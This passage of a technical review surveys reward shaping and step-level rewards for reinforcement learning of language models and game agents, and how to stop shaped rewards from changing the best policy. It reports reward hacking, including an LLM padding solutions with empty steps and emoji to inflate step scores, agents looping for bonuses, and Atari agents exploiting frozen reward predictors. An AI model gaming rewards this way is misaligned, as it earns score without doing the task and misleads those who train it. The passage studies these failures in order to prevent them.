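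In this early study, Gao and colleagues added learned scores to a verifier's reward and trained Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models with PPO. They gave the step scores a weight of 1 and a correct answer a weight of 5. The table shows the accuracy of the smallest general-purpose model on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Verifier only | 30.6% |
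| Verifier + outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Verifier + raw step scores | 11.2% after one pass through the data |
| Verifier + normalised step scores | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
| Verifier + Clip | 30.3% |
| Verifier + Delta | 30.7% |
| Verifier + Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The outcome reward model did not help, probably because it estimates what the verifier already measures. The raw step scores did serious damage because the model learned to write many short steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and later single words and emoji. One such solution received a total reward of 146. At these weights, six empty steps scoring 0.9 each earn more reward than a correct answer.

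The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) traces this kind of exploitation to the practice of adding up step scores, which also adds up their errors. Gao and colleagues proposed two rules that limit the total. For a solution of K steps with scores p₁ to p_K:

- Clip: rₖ = min(pₖ − η, 0), where η is a threshold
- Delta: rₖ = pₖ − pₖ₊₁, except that the second-to-last step receives its own score and the last step receives 0

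For example, a four-step solution with a weak third step might receive these rewards, with η = 0.7:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Clip | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Delta | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |

Clip never gives a positive reward, so padding can't increase the total. With Delta, reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. For step 2, this is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which is its own score, so it gains nothing from coming before a bad step. The total over all steps always equals the first step's score, however many steps the model adds. Delta is related to potential-based shaping.

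Compared with the verifier alone, the two rules together raised accuracy by 0.9 points and improved nearly every measure across six models. The experiments show more clearly that unrestricted step scores are dangerous than that restricted ones are valuable.

### Rewarding progress

Another way to make padding worthless is to reward the change in the chance of success instead of the apparent correctness of a step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, defined the reward for a step as:

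r_pred = P(success after the step) − P(success before it)

Both probabilities refer to a separate model, the prover, completing the solution from that point. A step that repeats the question leaves the two probabilities equal, so it gets no reward. A useful step is rewarded even if the solution later goes wrong.

The choice of prover matters. Using the model being trained would give the same gradient as the final reward alone, because reinforcement learning already estimates that model's change in expected success. One alternative is to let the model make K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. Suppose a step raises the chance of success in one attempt from 5% to 15%:

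| Prover | Success before | Success after | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 15% | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 19% | 48% | 0.29 |
| Best of 32 | 81% | 99% | 0.19 |
| Best of 128 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.001 |

A very strong prover succeeds after good and bad steps alike, and a very weak one fails after both, so neither can be used to tell good steps from bad ones. Setlur and colleagues also found that rewarding a strong prover's chance of success directly, instead of how much each step changed that chance, produced models that only rephrased the question.

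They trained a predictor of this progress reward and added its output to the final reward for Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy ended more than 7 points higher than with the final reward alone, and training was about six times more sample-efficient. Earlier process reward models with automatic labels had gained only 1 or 2 points. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both sizes, so a prover can be weaker than the model it helps.

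PRIME, which Cui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoids step labels altogether. It uses a result from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). A second language model, π_φ, learns to predict the verifier's verdict, but its score for a solution has to take the form of a log-probability ratio against a fixed reference model, π_ref. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the score splits into one reward per token:

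r_t = c·log[π_φ(token t) / π_ref(token t)]

The constant c scales the reward. If π_φ gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the token's reward is 0.69c. PRIME keeps training π_φ on new verdicts as the policy changes, so π_φ is an online predictor, but those verdicts are still its only source of information about correctness. If the policy has not yet solved a problem, π_φ can usefully distinguish between the wrong answers only by using what it learned on other problems.

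Cui and colleagues report an average gain of 15.1% across several reasoning benchmarks. That figure compares the final model with the one before reinforcement learning, so it includes any gain that training on the verifier's rewards alone would have produced. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) later applied the same construction to whole actions by agents that shop on websites or solve visual puzzles.

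### Answers the model almost never gives

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested whether denser rewards can teach a model something it almost never does. In one task, the model had to produce an exact film quotation about a box of chocolates. The dense reward increased as the model's text needed fewer single-character edits to match the quotation. The other task was an AIME problem whose answer is 117. In one condition, Clay and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to suppress the right answer.

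| Model and task | Success before | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.5% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME answer suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

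Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours with "negligible support" in the original model. Their results support this where the original model succeeded between about 0.3% and 4% of the time. Where they measured 0%, the dense reward failed too. Edit distance gives some credit to almost any text, so a lack of reward doesn't explain the failure on the quotation. More likely, the model found no series of small improvements that led to the exact words.

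The reward for the AIME problem was also far more informative than most predictors could be. A 32-billion-parameter language model checked for five milestones that Clay and colleagues had chosen for this one problem. The milestones were worth 0.6 in total, with later ones worth more. A correct answer earned 1, and a final answer of 118 earned 0.6. Repetition and missing formatting lowered the reward. Training and testing used the same problem, so the result doesn't show that a general-purpose predictor could do this on new problems.

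The suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6 although it never gave the right answer. Clay and colleagues interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But a model that answered 118 every time would earn the same reward, so the suppressed model may have settled on 118 as the most plausible wrong answer.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested more general methods on a task where the model's initial success rate was zero. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. They tried three methods: the progress reward from Setlur and colleagues, one that improves credit assignment by sampling completions from each step, and one that encourages varied answers. All three failed, as did training on the final reward alone.

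The progress reward failed at first because the prover never reached the goal either, so the prover's chance of success was zero before and after every step. Prakash and Buvanesh then used provers that solved 65% and 85% of the problems. About half of the steps earned a non-zero reward, but the model still never succeeded, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect the provers solved the problem too differently from the model. They also had to write their own versions of several methods, which may have contributed to the failures. All the methods worked on an easier graph, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

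The model did learn to solve problems with ten branches of ten nodes from the final reward alone when half of the training problems had five branches of five nodes. The easier problems had to require the same skill. When they had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then guess, and when their paths had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching.

### Exploration or better use of samples

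Most of the measured benefit probably comes from making better use of answers the model could already produce. HERO's best results came from training on easy-to-verify problems, which Tao and colleagues had selected because a sampled solution had already passed the verifier. If the main benefit were finding new answers, training on problems whose sampled solutions had failed should have produced larger gains. HERO was also scored on single attempts, and those scores improve whenever a model more consistently gives right answers it could already produce.

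In tests by Gao and colleagues, training with the verifier and the two rules together raised the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.5% to 60.5% on its most likely answer and from 48.3% to 58.2% on randomly sampled answers. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the model more consistent. The step scores also raised the chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts above that with the verifier alone, which suggests that the model explored somewhat more widely.

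Setlur and colleagues provide better evidence of exploration. With up to 128 attempts per problem, their progress reward raised the success rate by more than 7 points compared with the final reward alone. At 64 attempts or more, the model trained on the final reward alone did worse than the model before reinforcement learning, probably because training had made its answers less varied. The model trained with the progress reward also solved many problems that the original model hadn't solved in 256 attempts.

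The original model may have been able to solve those problems. A model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 28% of the time, and Clay and colleagues' dense reward raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model from close to that rate to 48.8%. The exploration shown so far therefore consists mainly of making rare correct answers common. In none of these experiments has adding a denser reward produced a correct answer where the measured success rate was zero.

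## Can the added reward change which behaviour is best, and how can that be prevented?

The added reward can change which behaviour is best even when the predictor judges progress correctly, because the composite reward includes the predictor's score at every step. An agent that knows where the goal is may then get more reward by staying away from it. Potential-based shaping provably prevents this, but it also removes much of the guidance. Other remedies shrink the predicted reward once it stops helping, or use it only to gather experience.

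### A loop that pays more than the goal

Suppose that an agent is 20 steps from a goal that pays 1 and ends the episode, with γ = 0.99. A door leads toward the goal, and the predictor rightly scores opening it as progress. The agent can also open and close the door repeatedly, a loop of two steps, and receive an added reward b now and on every return. The two options are worth:

- Goal: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82
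- Loop: b·(1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = b / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50b

Looping is therefore better whenever b is above about 0.016, or less than 2% of the reward for reaching the goal.

This comparison leaves out any predicted reward on the way to the goal. If each of the 20 steps also gives a reward of b, the direct route is worth 18.2b + 0.82, and the threshold for b rises to about 0.026. A designer might well exceed it, for example by splitting a total reward of 1 evenly over the 20 steps. That gives b = 0.05, at which the direct route is worth 1.73 and the loop 2.51.

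A higher discount factor makes the problem worse. At γ = 0.999, the goal is worth 0.98 and the loop about 500b, so the loop is worth more whenever b exceeds 0.002. Designers often raise γ to make a distant goal count for more, but this increases the value of an endless loop much faster.

*ELLA* (2021), which describes a method that rewards an agent for completing sub-tasks, cites a well-known case of an agent learning to ride a bicycle that circled the goal, collecting reward on every lap. Motif's episodic count would limit the total reward from the door loop to about 1.2b, so looping would give more reward than reaching the goal only if b exceeded 0.68.

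### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that lack a particular form. In that form, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s', it receives the discounted change:

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

To see why this leaves the best behaviour unchanged, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

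[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, so the sum telescopes to:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final potential is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of an episode that never ends, because γᵀ shrinks toward 0 (as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials have a limit). Nothing the agent does can affect −Φ(s₀), so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Chance events don't matter either, since the sum holds for every possible sequence of states. Starting the sum from any state s and action a gives:

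Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The best action in each state is therefore also unchanged.

Repeatedly opening and closing the door no longer gives the agent a net gain. Suppose the potential is 0.50 with the door closed and 0.55 with it open. Opening the door then adds a reward of 0.99 × 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.0445, and closing it adds 0.99 × 0.50 − 0.55 = −0.055. An agent that loops forever receives a discounted total of −0.50, while one that goes to the goal receives −0.50 + 0.82 = 0.32. Going to the goal is better by 0.82, the same margin as without the added reward.

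*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse, that without assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is always safe.) The converse is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a particular added reward does harm in a particular game.

A good potential speeds learning by revealing an action's consequences sooner. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) recommend a potential close to V*(s), the best return available from each state. If the potential equals V*(s) in the example above, a step toward the goal yields 0 and a step away yields about −0.016, so the agent can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. The slides also give the example of balancing a pole when the task penalises only a crash. Using the negative of the pole's tilt as the potential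 quickly gives the agent evidence that tipping over is bad. A poor potential can waste exploration and slow learning, but it doesn't change the optimal policy.

### What happens when an episode ends

The proof requires F to use the same γ as the agent's return, and Φ to depend only on the state. An online predictor changes Φ during training, but the terms still cancel if the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount credited when it arrived.

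The potential must also be 0 in every state that ends the episode, whether the agent has succeeded or failed. Otherwise the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and it depends on where and when the episode ended. Suppose γ = 0.99, the goal gives a reward of 1, and a designer sets Φ = 10 everywhere, which carries no information about progress. Ignoring the shared −Φ(s₀), an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps gets 0.82 from the goal and 8.18 from the remaining term, for a total of 9.00. An agent that falls into a pit after five steps gets 9.51 from the remaining term alone. Setting the potential of the goal and the pit to 0 removes the advantage of falling.

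If the learning algorithm treats a time limit as the end of the episode, the final state's potential also has to be 0. If it treats the limit as an interruption and estimates the reward still to come, it should keep that state's potential in the estimate.

The drawback of the zero at the end is that the last step of a failed episode takes back all the credit the agent has gained. To avoid this, *ELLA* adds a bonus λ whenever the agent completes a relevant sub-task and subtracts the bonuses only at the end of a successful episode, so that the episode has the same return as under the sparse reward alone. Subtracting them after a failure would leave that episode with a return of zero and could remove the gain in learning speed, so *ELLA* keeps those bonuses and limits the size of λ.

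A suitable limit on λ follows from the value of the slowest success. If an episode lasts at most 100 steps and γ = 0.99, a success is worth at least 0.37. With no more than ten bonuses per episode, any λ below 0.037 ensures that a failure never earns more than a success.

### What a learned predictor loses in this form

The theorem does not cover Motif's reward. Motif gives a reward when a message appears and subtracts nothing when the agent moves on. The episodic count also makes the reward depend on earlier events in the episode, not only on the current state.

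This probably matters little on the sparse *NetHack* tasks once the agent has succeeded. Even with unlimited repetition and no discounting, the agent would need nearly 2,800 different messages with a score of 1.5 to match the reward for one success. On the score task, which weighted the two rewards equally, the predicted reward could more easily have changed the optimal policy.

Using Motif's scores directly as potentials would not work. Most *NetHack* screens have no message, so an agent would gain reward when "The door opens." appeared and lose it on the next blank screen. To avoid this, the predictor would have to score the door being open instead of the event of it opening. The reward would also be noisier, because if the errors in two consecutive scores are independent, their difference has about twice the variance of either one.

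The larger loss is in exploration. Before the agent's first success, the task reward is zero, so every policy has the same shaped return of −Φ(s₀). An agent that could calculate its returns exactly would have no reason to approach the goal. The potential helps only because a real agent learns about the immediate gain before it learns about the later penalty that cancels it.

The formula for Q_shaped shows that this help is temporary. With shaping, a learner that stores its action values in a table and starts them all at 0 behaves exactly like an unshaped learner that starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s). The potential is therefore an initial guess that experience gradually replaces. An ordinary added reward, by contrast, keeps attracting the agent to high-scoring states for as long as training includes it.

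Potential-based rewards had little effect in Knox and Stone's comparison but sped up learning on most of Goyal and colleagues' tasks. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) note that practitioners rarely use the potential-based form and usually prefer carefully designed rewards that may be biased.

### The missing zero point

A predictor trained on comparisons can also change the optimal policy because its scores have no fixed zero point. Comparing whole clips of the same length doesn't fix the zero point, because adding a constant c to the score at every step changes both clips' totals equally.

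If every episode lasts the same number of steps, the constant doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy receives the same extra reward. If episodes can end early, a positive constant encourages the agent to prolong the episode, and a negative one encourages it to end the episode sooner. The table uses the earlier example of a goal 20 steps away, with γ = 0.99, and adds a pit one step away that ends the episode without reward.

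| Constant per step | Walk to the goal | Never finish | Step into the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | 1.18 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.02 | 0.45 | −2.00 | −0.02 |
| −0.06 | −0.27 | −6.00 | −0.06 |

Collecting c forever is worth c / (1 − γ), so never finishing becomes better than reaching the goal once c exceeds 0.01, however close the goal is. The pit becomes better than the goal once c falls below about −0.048. Between those values, walking to the goal is still best, and a small negative c also encourages the agent to take a shorter route.

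Motif subtracts the average score, so the constant depends on who played the games in the dataset, not on the task. An agent better than those players would mostly receive positive rewards and could gain by prolonging the episode, while a worse one would mostly receive negative rewards and could gain by ending it. Motif removes the incentive to end the episode by replacing low scores with 0. Prolonging the episode resembles what SENSEI's agent did when it stayed beside the chest instead of opening it.

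Designers can avoid the problem by making all episodes equally long, or by choosing a reference behaviour, such as standing still, and setting its score to 0. They can also ask people to compare clips of different lengths, including clips in which the episode ends. If people judge these clips by their total scores, the labels contain some information about the constant, because it changes the difference between the totals. Designers can also use the scores as potentials, with the potential set to 0 at the end of each episode. Adding c to all the other potentials then changes every episode's return by −c.

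### Reducing the weight over time

The simplest way to restore the original objective is to reduce the mixing weight b during training. If b starts at 0.1 in the door example and falls by 2% after every episode, it drops below 0.016 after about 90 episodes, and from then on reaching the goal earns more reward than repeating the loop.

Whether the agent learns this depends on what it has found by then. If it has never reached the goal, the predicted reward is still its only reward, so reducing the weight doesn't change which behaviour is best. Once the weight reaches zero, the agent has no reward to guide it. Starting the reduction after the first successes, rather than after a fixed number of episodes, would prevent this loss of guidance, but an agent that never reaches the goal would still follow only the predicted reward.

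*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared decaying and constant weights for the RND novelty bonus on 61 Atari games. The decaying weight did better overall, but the best schedule varied between games. Some, such as *Carnival*, benefited from more exploration toward the end of training.

### Adjusting the weight by its effect on the task

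Chen and colleagues' method, EIPO, adjusts the weight automatically. It looks for the policy with the highest combined reward among those that earn as much task reward as the best task-only policy. Under this constraint, the added reward affects only the choice between policies that are equally successful at the task.

Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO estimates the comparison by training two policies together. One maximises the task reward alone. The other, the mixed policy, maximises:

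(1 + α)·r_env + r_added

This is equivalent to a mixing weight of 1 / (1 + α). At α = 0 the two rewards count equally, and at α = 3 the added reward counts for a quarter as much. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and EIPO periodically updates α:

α ← α − η·(estimated task return of the mixed policy − that of the task-only policy)

Here η is a step size. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α rises and the added reward has less influence; if it earns more, α falls.

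Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a small navigation task. Objects in a bottom corridor changed position every episode and kept producing novelty rewards, while the task reward was at the top of the map. The RND agent stayed in the corridor and did worse than an agent with no bonus. With EIPO, α fell during roughly the first half-million steps, while the agent explored, and rose after about a million steps, when the agent had found the task reward.

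The Atari comparisons used the estimated probability that one method would outscore another, with at least five seeds per game. RND had a 0.49 probability of outscoring the task reward alone, which is about chance. EIPO with RND had a 0.65 probability of outscoring the task reward alone and a 0.59 probability of outscoring the decaying weight. On a smaller set of games, EIPO also did better than RND with a weight tuned separately for each game, which suggests that changing the weight during training matters as well as choosing a good one.

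EIPO's advantage on hard-exploration games is less certain. On the games where RND had beaten training on the task reward alone, EIPO's average score was 436 on a scale normalised to PPO's results. A constant weight with the same reward normalisation scored 427, and a decaying weight scored 384. The confidence intervals run from about 100 to over 800, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The scores do suggest that EIPO improved on easy games without doing worse on hard ones.

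In sparse tasks, EIPO's comparison can't detect that the added reward is misleading until one of the policies succeeds, because both have a task return of zero before then. Chen and colleagues tested EIPO only with novelty bonuses, and the gains were less consistent when they replaced RND with a different bonus. They suggest that EIPO could also balance other added rewards, but a predictor's false positives don't fade with repeated visits as a novelty bonus does.

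### Learning an added reward that raises the task return

Instead of adjusting a single weight, a training system can learn the added reward itself and keep changing it to improve task performance. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, introduced ExploRS, which gives the agent the sum of three terms:

r_total = r_env + R_φ(s, a) + B(s)

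B is a count-based novelty bonus, and R_φ is a learned reward with adjustable parameters φ. ExploRS estimates how a small change in φ would alter the agent's next update, and how the updated policy would perform on the task reward. It then moves φ in the direction that raises the task return.

In the simplified version used in practice, ExploRS increases R_φ for an action relative to the alternatives if the action led to more task reward than the policy normally gets from that state, and decreases it if the action led to less. The learned reward moves information about a later success to the earlier actions that contributed to it, so it mainly helps with credit assignment.

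The learned reward can't speed up learning before the first success. Devidze and colleagues prove this for a simplified learner on a chain of states, with the goal n₁ steps to the right of the start and n₂ useless states to the left. Without the novelty bonus, the expected learning time grows exponentially with n₁, whether or not the agent has the learned reward. Learning takes n₁·(n₁ + n₂ + 2) steps with the bonus alone, and at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 with both the bonus and the learned reward. For n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40, that is at least half a million steps without the bonus, 1,240 with the bonus alone, and at most 62 with both.

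Experiments on a similar chain, a four-room grid and a task with one correct key among ten gave the same ranking. Devidze and colleagues also added "distractor" states that gave a small task reward of 0.01. In the key task, these states made three methods that learned a reward without a novelty bonus perform worse than no shaping, while ExploRS still performed best. The environments are very small, and ExploRS does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same at every stage of training.

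ReLara (2024) uses a second learning agent to produce an added reward for the first. The second agent learns from the task reward which of its outputs help. *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a simpler source, drawing the added reward from a probability distribution that describes how often visits to similar states have led to success. The distribution is wide where the agent has little experience, which produces some exploration, and narrows as evidence accumulates.

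These methods correct the added reward with evidence from the task, and none of them uses feedback from people or language models. A reward predictor can provide guidance before any evidence from the task exists. Combining the two approaches seems natural, for example by starting R_φ from a trained predictor, but the correction would still begin only after the first success.

### Letting feedback choose only where to explore

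Predicted scores can't change which behaviour is best if the policy never trains on them. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023) presents a system built on this principle, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE). It handles tasks in which the agent has to reach a specified state, such as placing an object in a particular position with a robot arm.

HuGE shows people two states that the agent has visited and asks which is closer to the goal. A Bradley-Terry model turns the answers into an estimated distance d(s) for each state. At the start of an episode, HuGE samples a visited state as a "breadcrumb" with probability proportional to exp(−α·d(s)). The agent returns to that state and explores at random from there.

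Suppose three states have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3. At α = 1, HuGE chooses them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A larger α gives the feedback more weight, and at α = 0 the feedback has no effect. Adding the same constant to all three distances leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the missing zero point does not affect the choice here.

The policy learns from the resulting experience by hindsight relabelling. If the agent set out for one place and ended up in another, HuGE treats the episode as a successful example of reaching the second place. The policy learns to imitate the actions that led there, so it can learn from every episode without a reward function or human judgement.

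False feedback can send the agent to the wrong part of the environment, but it can't teach the policy that reaching the wrong state is a success. Because states are selected randomly, every visited state keeps some chance of being chosen, so the agent can eventually explore elsewhere. Torne and colleagues say that bad feedback slows exploration while the policy still converges to the optimal solution. This convergence depends on the agent eventually reaching the goal, which could take far too long if the distance estimate is very wrong.

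The paper reports that HuGE learned multi-stage navigation and manipulation tasks in simulation from comparisons made by more than a hundred untrained crowdsourced participants, and that it also worked on physical robots. However, the method suits fewer tasks than an added reward does, because the goal has to be a state that the designer can specify and the agent needs to be able to return to places it has been. A task such as surviving as long as possible in *NetHack* doesn't meet these requirements.

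### Training separate policies to explore

*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) also keeps the two rewards separate, but doesn't require a goal state. Its algorithm, IRPO, copies a base policy several times and trains each copy for a few updates on a different intrinsic reward. IRPO then measures how much task reward each copy earns and calculates how changing the base policy would have affected that amount.

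The second calculation measures how a small change to the base policy would affect each copy's task return. Such a change shifts the copy's starting point and therefore the policy it reaches after its updates. IRPO records how each update depends on the one before and applies the chain rule back through them to the base policy. It then averages the results over the copies, giving copy k a weight proportional to exp(J_k/τ), where J_k is its task return and τ controls how strongly the best copy dominates. If three copies have task returns of 0, 0 and 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the third gets almost 99% of the weight.

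The base policy therefore learns to be a good starting point for exploration. In an example with a single policy parameter θ, the task reward is highest at θ = 0 and the intrinsic reward at θ = −2. Each intrinsic update moves θ a fifth of the remaining distance to −2. The base policy settles at about 4.1, because five such updates take a copy from there to 0. IRPO returns that copy, which is optimal for the task even though the intrinsic reward is highest elsewhere.

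However, this works only if some starting point leads to the best policy after the chosen number of updates, which Cho and Tran acknowledge is not guaranteed. IRPO also needs at least one copy to find some task reward, since otherwise there is nothing to trace back.

Cho and Tran tested IRPO on nine sparse-reward tasks, most of them mazes, with ten seeds each. Its final performance was the best on seven tasks and tied for best on the other two. Adding a novelty bonus to the task reward in the usual way barely improved on PPO in the three grid tasks and failed completely on a robot-reaching task. They attribute this to the difficulty of assigning credit when the reward is a changing sum.

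IRPO's intrinsic rewards encouraged the agent to spread out through the environment. Replacing them with random ones reduced performance in one maze and made little difference to average performance in another, so the method tolerates poor intrinsic rewards to some extent. But Cho and Tran did not test learned predictors, and a faulty one could lead every copy to the same state it wrongly rates highly, whereas random rewards lead copies in different directions.

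### When guidance provably saves samples

Preserving the best policy doesn't guarantee faster learning. Gupta and colleagues studied when guidance provably reduces the experience an agent needs. Their guidance is an estimate Ṽ(s) of the best return available from each state, which has to satisfy:

V*(s) ≤ κ·Ṽ(s) for every state

κ is the factor by which the estimate Ṽ may be too low. The paper's algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, starts from a standard method that gives rarely tried actions a bonus, and uses Ṽ in two ways instead of adding it to the reward. It makes the bonus roughly proportional to Ṽ/√n after n tries, so unpromising states attract less exploration. It also caps its own estimate of each state's value at κ·Ṽ(s).

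The cap lets the agent abandon whole regions. Suppose the best return from a junction is 0.8 and a corridor to the left has Ṽ = 0.4. With κ = 1.5, the corridor can be worth at most 0.6, so the agent soon stops entering it and doesn't have to explore the rooms behind it. With κ = 2.5, the cap is 1.0, which is too high to rule out the corridor.

Gupta and colleagues prove a limit on regret, the total reward lost over T episodes compared with the best policy. Its leading term is proportional to:

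H·κ·Ṽ_max·√(S·A·T)

H is the episode length, Ṽ_max the highest estimate, A the number of actions, and S the number of states that the guidance can't rule out. In ordinary exploration, the count includes every state. If the agent starts in the middle of a maze and the guidance rules out one half, S falls by half. Where this term dominates, the agent then needs half as many episodes to reach the same average loss per episode.

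Simulations in small mazes agreed with the analysis. The guidance helped much more in a maze with a long useless corridor than in one with a single path, where there was nothing to rule out. Moderate errors (κ of 1.2 or 1.5) made little difference, while very large ones slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal. In these simulations, Ṽ was a randomly rescaled copy of the true values, so its errors always stayed within a known factor, which is not guaranteed for a predictor trained on feedback.

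The cap makes false negatives more dangerous than false positives. The opposite is true of an added reward, where a false positive can trap the agent but a single false negative usually does little harm. An overestimate in the cap only makes the agent explore more than necessary, but a score of 0 on the one path to the goal violates the condition on Ṽ and can make the agent abandon that path for good.

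## Why can predicted reward keep rising while true performance falls?

Training against a reward predictor favours behaviour that the predictor scores highly, whether that behaviour is good or only overrated. As training continues, the overrated share can grow until true performance stops improving while predicted reward keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. It can ruin an agent that already performs well, whereas a false peak traps an agent at the start.

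### Selecting for errors

The effect appears even in a single choice. Suppose the true values of n options follow a standard normal distribution, and a predictor scores each one with an independent random error of the same average size. Choosing the option with the highest score gives these averages:

| Number of options | Score of the chosen option | Its true value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
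| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The errors average zero over all the options but make up half the winner's score, because a lucky error helps an option win.

The true value still rises in every row, so errors of this kind make the predictor too optimistic without making the choice worse. For a decline, some bad behaviour has to score higher than good behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

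| Output | How often the model produces it | True acceptability | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A test on ordinary outputs would make this predictor look good, since its scores have a correlation of about 0.88 with true acceptability. The trouble is that the worst output has the highest score. If the system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the averages become:

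| Outputs drawn | Predicted reward | True acceptability | Chance of choosing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.633 | 0.582 | 64% |
| 200 | 0.640 | 0.409 | 98% |

Mild selection helps because it mostly replaces B with A, but stronger selection picks C. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect without drawing 200 outputs at a time, because each update makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

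An imperfect predictor doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a predictor that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting by its scores does no harm. (For an agent that can end or prolong its episodes, a constant error can matter.)

### Freezing a predictor after a successful run

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) is the founding experiment on this problem in games. It trained agents on nine Atari games without the game's reward and hid the on-screen score so that neither the agent nor the predictor could read it.

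Each agent began by imitating three to nine episodes from an expert player. It then trained on the output of a predictor, a neural network that scored the latest four frames. Meanwhile, an annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips from the agent's play, and the predictor kept training on the answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula on the sum of its scores over each clip. A full run lasted 50 million steps and used 6,800 comparisons, which covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with more game points, so the researchers could measure the true objective exactly.

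Agents trained this way beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and outperformed people in *Pong* and *Enduro*. The researchers included *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* because they are hard to explore. In the last two, agents made no progress from comparisons alone and also needed the demonstrations.

Ibarz and colleagues took the predictor from the best run of each game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Although the new agents had a fully trained predictor from the start, they did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their predictor. They did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In those three games, predicted return climbed while the game score collapsed. The published curves show one run per game.

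Ibarz and colleagues attribute the problem to the timing of predicted rewards. Predicted and true reward generally agreed well when summed over 1,000 steps, but less well over 25 steps. A comparison of two clips doesn't reveal which moment made one of them better, so a predictor might reward the frames just before the agent picks up a key. The agent could then collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away. Sparse rewards make the problem worse because most pairs of clips contain no points, and the annotator can only call them equal.

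With online feedback, an exploit the agent uses often also appears often in the clips sent for comparison, and the new labels lower its predicted reward. Even so, Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score temporarily fall as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. They found persistent exploitation only when the predictor was frozen.

### Human labels that trapped the agent

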